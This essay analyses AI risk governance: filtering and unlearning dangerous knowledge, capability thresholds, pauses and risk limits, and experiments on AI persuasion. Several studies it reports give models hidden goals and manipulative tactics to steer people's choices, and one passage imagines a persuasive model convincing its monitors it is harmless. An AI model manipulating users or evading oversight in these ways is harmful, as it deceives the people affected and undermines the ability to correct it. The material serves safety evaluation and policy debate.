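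Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to make filtered-out knowledge harder to restore. Besides filtering out medical text, they repeatedly pushed the model away from the subject during training. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. This matters most for open-weight models, since a company that keeps its model on its own servers can control how customers retrain it.

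Filtering training data is unlikely to work for persuasive writing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific facts because these facts are precise and come from a small subset of the training documents. A model can learn persuasion from many kinds of documents, including advertisements, novels, sermons, court judgments and letters to the editor, and a developer that removed them all would lose much of its training data.

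Experiments with toxic language support the same conclusion. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because toxicity is a tendency that needs no precise knowledge. Persuasive writing needs no rare facts either, so it probably responds to filtering more like toxicity than like virology, though none of these experiments tested it.

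Filtering has a weakness even in biology. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but easy with a summary of a particular paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summaries. They lacked the facts but could still understand and use them, so a filtered model that can search the web may find much of what it is missing.

### Unlearning and the almost-general-purpose computer

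Filtering has to happen before training. Machine unlearning methods try to remove something from an existing model, or at least keep it out of the model's answers. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that these are separate aims, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. They describe an image model trained only on freely licensed pictures that can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included people's own photographs of the character.

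In safety, the difficulty is deciding what to remove from a model. High-school chemistry is enough to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing it would be absurd. A user can also supply missing information in a question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), similarly states that complete removal of a dangerous capability had "remained elusive technically" and might damage too many good uses.

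Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X", and they trace the mistake to an older debate. In 2002 the computer scientist Ed Felten heard that many people in Washington saw the general-purpose computer as a threat to copyright and much else. He replied in CITP Blog's *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer* that designers can only build either a machine that does everything any other computer can do or a device limited to a minute fraction of the interesting computations. In *Kling: The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Language*, Felten passed on an analogy from a reader, Arnold Kling, who compared the almost-general-purpose computer to a language designed to express some thoughts but not others.

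Felten's point applies almost unchanged to prose, because the only sure way to stop a model from writing appeals for fake charities is to stop it from writing appeals for real ones too. It applies less well to facts, since the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues come close to "everything but X", where X is a body of specialist biology, at least until someone gives them the missing papers.

Restricted access avoids the problem of removal by leaving the ability in place and checking who uses it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing legitimate security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. This is practical because relatively few organisations do such work, and they can usually show what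 they do. A similar scheme for persuasive writing would have to vet much of the population, and a fraudster could apply as a marketing consultant.

### A difference of degree

Ability in biology and cybersecurity also depends on general reasoning, so these fields may differ from fluent writing only in degree. Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software, for instance, came from general improvements, so no developer could remove it by deleting a set of documents from the training data. A model that reasons well enough might also work out biological facts that a filter had removed.

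There is little evidence on that last possibility, and it is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues compared protein models of different sizes, trained with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins made only 36% of the unfiltered models' gains in predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, but 99% of the gains for other proteins. Greater size therefore widened the gap on viruses. But even the largest of these models was small, most of the measured effect came from a single family of viruses, and a protein model cannot look anything up. The open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues is closer to how people use chatbots, and in that test general reading ability made up for much of the missing knowledge.

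The objection is therefore largely right about what is inside the model, and filtering will probably protect less as models get better at searching and reasoning. The objection is weaker on the other points of comparison. Better reasoning doesn't make an epidemic less deadly or give many more people a good reason to recover a virus. Better reasoning may lower some barriers, for example by helping a novice who gets stuck in the laboratory. But a developer that cannot remove an ability can often recognise requests for it, as Anthropic does with cybersecurity in Fable.

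Some misuses of general capabilities can also be blocked with less loss to legitimate users than others. Image generation is a general capability, but nude images are a recognisable category that most users can do without. A model cannot detect whether the person in such an image consented, so a developer that wants to prevent abuse has to refuse them all. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this worthwhile, but they would not consider it worthwhile to refuse all requests to write emails.

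Violent images are harder to define. A filter that looks for forbidden words might miss a request for "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid" (an example from Anderljung and Hazell) and block an innocent request about the breast stroke. A fake photograph of a politician at a rally that never took place is harder still, since everything in it might also appear in a genuine one.

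## Why threshold rules do not fit general capabilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds only for abilities that meet all five of its criteria, and fluent text generation clearly fails at least one. A year after publishing the criteria, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does fluent text meet it? |
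|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm | Partly. The path to one fraud is clear, but severe harm would take a great many frauds |
| Measurable | Tests of the ability closely track the potential for severe harm | No |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Not in any one event, but possibly in total |
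| Net new | Nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Partly. Scam letters are old, but cheap personal ones in bulk are newer |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it | No for fraud, uncertain for slow social harms |

The severity criterion does not require all the damage to happen in one event, so a large enough wave of fraud might meet it. At an average loss of $1,000, it would take 200 million victims to reach $200 billion. But a wave of that size would build over months or years, which makes the harm less instantaneous and gives banks, police and developers time to act.

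It is less clear whether the harm is net new. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at the same cost. In 2021 a fraudster could have hired people to write personal letters to 100,000 pensioners, but not for $1,000, so cheap personalized fraud probably qualifies. Some bulk writing does not, since GPT-2 was already producing passable comments for a public consultation in 2019.

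The clearest obstacle to a threshold for fluent text is measurement. A tester can measure how well a model writes, or how often its arguments change people's minds, but neither score corresponds closely to the harm.

### Harm can grow while the ability stays the same

Suppose a fraudster has $1,000 to spend, each message costs $1 to write and send, and 1% of recipients believe the message they get. The fraudster can send 1,000 messages and deceive 10 people. If the cost falls to one cent per message, the fraudster can send 100,000 messages and deceive 1,000 people. No test of persuasive skill would detect the change, because each message is as persuasive as before.

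The number of victims could rise even if the cheaper messages were much less persuasive. If only 0.1% of recipients believed them, the fraudster would still deceive 100 people, up from 10 at the start. A test of persuasion would show the 90% fall in the success rate but not the increase in victims.

The cost of each message also determines which frauds are worth attempting. At $1 a message and a 1% success rate, the fraudster spends $100 to find each victim, so a fraud that takes $50 from each one loses money. At one cent a message, finding a victim costs $1, and the same fraud earns $49 per victim.

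The real increase would probably be smaller. Spam filters catch some bulk messages, people grow warier, and the fraudster has to keep corresponding with 1,000 victims instead of 10, though a model can help with that too.

A developer could try to account for cost by writing a fraud threshold that specifies the price of a convincing message, much as OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity already covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". But the price can fall long after the tests, when the developer offers a discount or computing gets cheaper. The developer also has no obvious price to choose, because each time the price halves, the fraudster can send twice as many messages for the same money, and the price at which fraud becomes profitable differs from one fraud to the next.

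### What tests before release can show

Tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one set of tests on a common type of memory flaw, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws. When other researchers gave the same model a better set-up for the task, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. For this reason, OpenAI treats its own test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

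This is a serious weakness in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a developer may rely on a low score to justify a release. It hardly matters for fluency, because everyone already knows that models write well. But nobody knows before release how many fraudsters will use the model, whom they will target, or how well banks and victims will defend themselves. Testing the model more thoroughly would not answer those questions.

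Tests also use artificial tasks in place of real ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on similar questions, but real tasks do not come from such a set. They worry mainly that a model will do better in real use than in the test. With persuasion, a test could overstate or understate the model's real effect. A volunteer in an experiment may read a message more carefully than most people read their spam, while a lonely person who has exchanged messages with a fraudster for weeks may be far easier to persuade.

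Trials of a particular use can reveal more. The experiment in which students did worse after losing their AI tutor found harm from a very general ability, and a company could run a similar trial before selling a tutor to schools. Finding the same harm would be a good reason to change how students use the tutor, but a poor reason to stop training the underlying model, which also does thousands of other tasks. Barnett and Thiergart also suggest using evaluations as early warnings of which jobs AI is likely to automate. That could help governments and workers prepare without anyone having to set a score that stops development.

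### A pause with no exit

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 shows how a developer can stop work, fix a problem and resume. AI agents taking a hacking test had compromised an outside party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Separately, OpenAI had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for the company's latest models intended for release. During and after the pause, OpenAI isolated the systems that run untrusted code, cut riskier work off from the internet, and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. It also said it planned to revise its Preparedness Framework.

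The company held back its largest training run for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold but that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

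Astra was still very good at hacking when OpenAI released it. To reduce the risk, OpenAI changed Astra's training, the systems around it, and the rules on who could use it for what. OpenAI says in its framework that reducing risk usually does not require reducing capability.

Suppose a developer paused a new chatbot because it wrote too well. Customers pay for fluency, so the developer would have to look for safeguards that leave it intact. OpenAI lists three kinds of protection against malicious users: refusals, monitoring and access for trusted people only. Refusals and restricted access are impractical for ordinary writing. Monitoring is more promising, but much of the evidence on whether it catches fraudsters comes from watching real accounts. If the developer already had models on the market, it could collect that evidence from them and would have little reason to pause the new one.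 If it had none, the pause would delay collecting the evidence it needed to resume.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which almost 97% of experts thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately after a model crosses a risk threshold. The developer of a fluent chatbot could also halt, but would not know what to wait for.

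If one developer held back a fluent chatbot, fraudsters would use another model, so little fraud would be prevented. Google can apply similar reasoning under its Frontier Safety Framework, judging that a release probably adds little risk if similar public models have few protections. Coordinated pausing would not solve this problem, because it covers all similar models. Every major chatbot is fluent, so the whole industry would have to restrict its products.

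Raman and colleagues call comparing each new open-weight model with the last a "slippery slope", like the "boiling frog" effect. They are right that the comparison does not justify ignoring the total harm. Google's framework also considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were. Fraud happens constantly, but Google does not specify how to weigh that against the availability of other models. Even if the total harm is very large, withholding one fluent model would do little to reduce it.

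### Harms that build up slowly

The strongest objection to this argument is that some slow harms may become impossible to repair before anyone recognises them. Suppose hospitals gradually replace their interpreters with a translation model. Each hospital saves money, and most patients notice no difference. Colleges close their interpreting courses because graduates cannot find work. Fifteen years later, a study finds that the model often mistranslates symptoms in several languages, but few interpreters remain and training new ones will take years. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, this harm might count as irremediable even though it was not instantaneous.

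Raman and colleagues want thresholds to account for small harms that compound as well as single catastrophes. Their definition of intolerable risk includes severe harm from inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They expect the most likely insidious harms, such as long-term job losses or large-scale discrimination, to come from the cumulative effects of AI in critical areas of life.

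They also object that rules based on capabilities let developers avoid accountability for such harms. A company that writes its own criteria can set the severity threshold so high that its strictest commitments exclude most of the harm its products do. The blogger thezvi complains in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable risks. The measurability requirement may be self-reinforcing, since a company has less reason to learn to measure a harm that its framework leaves out. OpenAI keeps a list of Research Categories for capabilities that need more study before it can set thresholds, but it did not add persuasion to that list when it dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025.

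The objection is convincing against anyone who claims that slow harms are minor, but it does not show that pausing a model's development is the right way to deal with them. A risk can be serious and still have no threshold. OpenAI, for example, treats nuclear weapons as a Research Category, with no High or Critical threshold, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings.

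A pause would not have helped the hospitals either. At the start, the model might have passed any reasonable test of translation. Fifteen years later, the hospitals depended on it, so withdrawing it would have harmed patients too. It would have been more useful to require hospitals to keep some interpreters and have them check a sample of the model's translations every year. Raman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about misinformation. They suggest restricting deployment in certain areas, or requiring better safeguards as models improve, rather than halting development.

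The complaint about accountability is harder to answer. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work covers many harms that are not severe enough for its framework, but the framework sets no thresholds or release conditions for that work. If a company leaves a harm out of its framework, someone else needs a clear duty to deal with it, and for many slow harms nobody has that duty.

The case for delay is also stronger when a general ability is new and unreleased than it is for fluent text generation, which has been available for years. Suppose one developer has a model that can imitate anyone in a live video call, while banks still use such calls to confirm large payments. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists society's preparedness among the factors that determine risk. A delay could give the banks time to introduce other checks, and it could end once they had, even if the model had not changed.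 It would help only until another company released an equivalent model, and someone would have to judge when enough banks were ready.

### Limits on risk

A rule could limit the estimated risk from a model instead of its abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives examples of such limits from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For nuclear power in the UK, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, while a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

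A limit on the expected number of fraud victims would have accounted for the fall in the cost of a message, because the estimate would have risen from 10 to 1,000. Fraud is also common enough to produce statistics, unlike AI-assisted epidemics. But whoever made the estimate would have to separate the frauds that a model made possible from those that would have happened anyway. Regulators would then have to divide the harm among developers. If ten companies each accounted for a tenth of it, each could be under the limit even though their combined harm exceeded it.

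The paper considers estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for such decisions, and warns that a risk limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. For now, it recommends that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds. This approach is sensible for biological weapons, where more ability plausibly means more risk, but it does not work for fluent text, because the same level of ability can lead to 10 victims or 1,000.

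Many older industries set two limits on risk, a practice that fits general capabilities better. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk between the two must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means that a company has to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under such a rule, a chatbot developer would have to keep working to reduce fraud for as long as it sold the product, but would not have to stop selling it. Critics call this standard vague, and a regulator would still have to decide how much effort was enough.

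### Waiting for evidence of harm

A rule could also respond to harm that has already happened. OpenAI's two-week pause followed an incident, and the company could identify weaknesses in its research systems and fix them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a similar process for safety incidents in general. Reports may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and staff then look for the root cause and try to prevent a repeat. This is much harder with fraud, because a scam email rarely shows which model wrote it. In the hospital example, patients might receive bad translations for years before there was an incident to report.

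Waiting for incidents also means accepting some harm. Raman and colleagues argue that policy should prevent intolerable harms from ever occurring. That is clearly right for epidemics, but the first cases of fraud are bad for the victims without being catastrophic, and banks and developers can learn from them what to look for.

Raman and colleagues sketch a threshold rule that would apply when malicious use of a model increased the reach of misinformation by x% and engagement with it passed y%. They leave both numbers open, and choosing them would be difficult. Social media companies, not AI developers, have most of the data, and a sudden rise might be due to an election rather than a new model.

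Their proposal for discrimination is more practical. Auditors would regularly compare the rates at which different groups get a good outcome, and a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 would typically indicate little disparity. If a lender used a model to assess applications and approved 60% of one group but 42% of another, the ratio would be 0.7, which is low enough to investigate. Raman and colleagues add that the ratio is meaningful only if auditors also check people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group, since an average for all women could hide worse treatment of older women.

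This kind of discrimination builds up over thousands of small decisions, yet an auditor can detect it because one lender makes the decisions and keeps records of them. The lender can stop using the model for loans until it has corrected the problem and a new audit shows that the disparity has gone, while other uses of the model, such as writing emails, can continue.

Raman and colleagues would also let regulators bar models from high-stakes uses such as healthcare and lending before any harm appears, while estimates of the risk are still very uncertain. Such a ban could have protected the hospital patients, but it could also have denied translation to patients whose hospital had never employed anyone who spoke their language.

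## Persuasion as a disputed case

Persuasion is the general capability that developers have come closest to governing with thresholds. OpenAI set levels for it in 2023 and dropped them in April 2025, and Google added a threshold five months later. Persuasion is also unusually well studied. Three research groups have tested AI persuasion on about 100,000 people in total, so there is some evidence for assessing the companies' arguments.

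### How the rules changed

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated a model's persuasive ability as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definition of Critical as content persuasive enough to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest". High meant roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI could not release a model while it posed a High risk, or keep training one while it posed a Critical risk.

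OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ended this arrangement. Persuasion would now fall under the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its five criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where media came from, and to its support for state laws on the same subject. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that the company would stop assessing this risk before releasing a model.

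By contrast, Google announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation that September in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably lead to severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. The definition includes no threshold for a substantial change in belief and no list of the settings that count. Google still called the level exploratory in April 2026, when it added lower warning levels for some other risks but not for this one.

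The European Union's rules define manipulation mainly by its results. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the Act, takes a similar approach. Goldman and Kahn report that in April 2025 some members of the European Parliament objected that the code's latest draft had made it optional to test models for their potential to spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

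In 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is also its public summary under the Code, reintroduced persuasion as a risk. It lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or election interference. The other three categories have three tiers each, but manipulation has none, so there is no persuasion test score at which OpenAI would hold a model back. OpenAI does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. It calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it.

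### How persuasive models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move each person towards a position the researchers had chosen, and the person rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, opinions moved 9.4 points further than in a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

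Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. The most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence. Models that followed it moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

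Those results did not show whether AI was more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten British policy issues, using the same kind of scale. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

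| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to the debaters' length and speed | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two studies was reliably better than the AI.

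The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups, the more claims a persuader made, the more opinions moved. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which partners were making them.

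This helps explain why persuasion is hard to separate from usefulness. A model persuades by quickly supplying a lot of relevant information, which is also what people use chatbots for. A developer could impose the same limits on length and speed, but then anyone who wanted a full explanation of a tax form would get it slowly and in parts.

Accuracy is easier to separate from persuasiveness, although in the 2025 experiments the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, against 78% with other instructions. But the falsehoods did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. Training models on a selection of successful conversations made their claims more accurate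 without making them less persuasive. A developer can therefore require accuracy without losing much persuasiveness, though a model could still choose only the true facts that favour one side.

Changing an opinion is also easier than changing what someone does. In the last of the 2026 experiments, canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to win donations to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Participants gave real money, but the amounts were too small to establish whether people could be persuaded to make larger sacrifices.

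### Ability and propensity

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade, so the results measure ability rather than propensity, which is how often a model tries to influence people in a particular way. The results also do not separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons that a person can weigh, and manipulation as bypassing that person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

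Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure both ability and propensity in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while others read cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering someone towards a riskier fund. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive.

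The funds and supplements were fictitious. Participants could also back their choice with what they believed was part of their own bonus. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts, and the first three rows cover only people who began on the opposite side.

| Result | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
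| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Staked bonus money on the investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave bonus money to a policy cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was very effective with investments and weak with supplements, so a test in one field would have poorly predicted results in the other. Results also differed between India and the two Western countries. For policy causes and supplements, the differences in money were small enough to be due to chance.

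A language model judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. The judge found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was only given a hidden goal. Yet the extra manipulation changed few additional minds. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, while maligning another group or casting doubt on other sources of information correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have appealed to fear more often when people were already resisting.

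Even the lower rate does not describe ordinary use, since the model still had a hidden goal. The researchers came closest to ordinary use in simulated conversations where the model only had to help someone reach a decision. In those conversations, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic.

A regulator who wanted a threshold would have to choose between limiting how many people's minds a model changes and limiting its use of manipulative tactics. The first limit would catch honest argument as well as manipulation. The second would target the wrongdoing more directly, but it would also count failed attempts, and the tactics are hard to recognise. The automated judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases.

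Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a single score for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory sorts models into a green zone for routine release, a yellow zone that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a red zone that requires suspending development or release. On this score, it put most models in the yellow zone and none in the red. In its experiments, 8,913 participants discussed nine topics with ten models and rated their opinions from 1 to 10 before and after. The laboratory treated a significant shift as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so someone convinced by a good argument would count the same as someone the model had misled. The yellow rating is evidence that these models could change opinions, but not that they were manipulative or that anyone came to harm.

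The laboratory also had models try to persuade other models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models this way in version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, and found that the reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. A form of extra training reduced the shifts in opinion by up to 62%. Such tests are cheap and expose nobody to manipulation, but a model's stated opinion is a doubtful substitute for a person's. The tests may matter more in their own right as AI agents begin to negotiate with each other.

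### Elections and markets

None of these experiments measured an election result or a market. The participants were paid volunteers, and in the 2026 political experiments they talked for a median of 14 minutes. Most voters would not give a campaign's chatbot that long. Hackenburg and colleagues note that large-scale influence usually depends more on how many people see a message than on how persuasive it is.

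The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. The 2026 team followed up with its participants after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave.

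A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. If a campaign got 1% of voters to hold one of these conversations, and the 13-point shift in agreement translated into 13 votes in every 100, it would win over 0.13% of the electorate, enough to decide only a very close race. That conversion is probably far too generous, since a shift in agreement is not the same as a shift in votes. If the conversations took place ten months before the vote and their effect faded as it did in the experiment, the figure would be about 0.02%.

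Reaching people is less of an obstacle when they come to the chatbot themselves. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind these chatbots could skew public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A slight slant repeated over many conversations might have more effect than a campaign's best effort, though nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. A company's rules for its customers don't protect against the company itself, so this risk calls for outside scrutiny of how models answer political questions.

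The investment results suggest a possible risk to markets. A model with a hidden goal persuaded many people to prefer a different fund, and more of them then staked a little money on their choice. A bank or broker that built such a goal into its assistant could do real damage. But the funds were imaginary, nobody had prior views about them, and the researchers did not report a later follow-up. In Google DeepMind's own summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

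### The argument over OpenAI's decision

Several of the experts Goldman and Kahn quoted in 2025 thought OpenAI had made a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, said language models were becoming more persuasive and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was troubled that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing it. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states.

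Radsch's point exposes a gap in the evidence. The 2026 experiments found that AI outperformed people with nearly every kind of participant, but all the participants were adults who had chosen to join an online survey panel, so the results cannot show how a lonely 13-year-old would respond. Yet rules for products that children use would protect that child better than a threshold for catastrophic harm, since the model might be safe for most adults and fall far below any such threshold.

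A safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously supported OpenAI, saying its terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with malicious persuasion. He argued that the risk was hard to test before release and vaguer than that of a chemical or cyber attack. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, describing the change as a possible shift towards treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

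Experiments since then have weakened the first half of the anonymous researcher's argument. Developers can measure persuasive effects before release, and according to King, Google DeepMind uses these methods to test its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The cost is modest. The 2026 study paid participants about £12 an hour, so pay for 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes would come to around £2,800, not counting the surveys, the control group or the researchers' time. The second half has held up better. A tester can now say that a model moves opinions by 13 points, but nobody knows how much severe harm to expect from 13 points, or whether 20 would be intolerable.

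Google makes a different argument for restraint. It expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms and thinks social defences against large-scale misuse are viable. Google uses this argument only against costlier protection from model theft, not against testing or safeguards before release. It still recommends the same level of security for a highly manipulative model as for one that could help with biological or cyber attacks.

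Mowshowitz rejects the idea that society can always respond. At the old Critical level, a model could convince almost anyone, including the people who would have to organise the response, of almost anything. The usual test of whether a harm is reversible would then fail, because the victims would no longer want to reverse it. Such a model might also persuade people that it was not especially persuasive. Mowshowitz thinks the danger begins well below the Critical level, and that a preparedness framework should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. But he agrees that society and other teams at OpenAI should deal with the milder forms of persuasion.

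Present models are a long way from being able to make almost anyone act against their own interests. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. The result is striking, but most of these people had little at stake, and about half did not change sides. Changing someone's view on a policy, or getting 21 pence out of a £1 windfall, falls far short of that level of persuasion.

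It is less clear how much warning there would be. The 2025 experiments suggest that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds only about 1.6 points of persuasion, and some theories of communication hold that persuasion has firm psychological limits. However, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after the main training run. A new training method could therefore produce a jump in persuasiveness that nobody would predict from a model's size. The newest models in these trials, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also no longer the most capable available.

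### Different tools for ordinary and extreme persuasion

Mowshowitz and OpenAI may disagree less than they seem to, because they have different kinds of persuasion in mind. OpenAI's replacement measures suit persuasion as it exists now. The ability is nearly universal, its effects are moderate and usually fade, and the harm depends on who uses it and for what. Someone who discovers a covert campaign can expose it, and a regulator can stop a bank from steering its customers. Holding back one model would achieve little, as with fluent writing.

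All of these remedies work only if people can still recognise the harm and want to stop it. If a model could remove that ability or desire in most people who talked to it, monitoring after release would come too late, and the monitors might be among those it had persuaded. Extreme persuasion would then resemble the dangers developers designed thresholds for, and the right time to act would be before release.

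A threshold for extreme persuasive ability would be difficult to write. Testers cannot ethically try to talk people into ruining themselves, so they would have to infer extreme ability from milder tests. Akbulut and colleagues kept their stakes low for this reason. Few customers need a model that can talk almost anyone into anything, but removing the ability would also be difficult because it might come from the same knowledge and reasoning that they do need. The developer might have to restrict who could talk to the model and have its own staff read the answers only through a filter.

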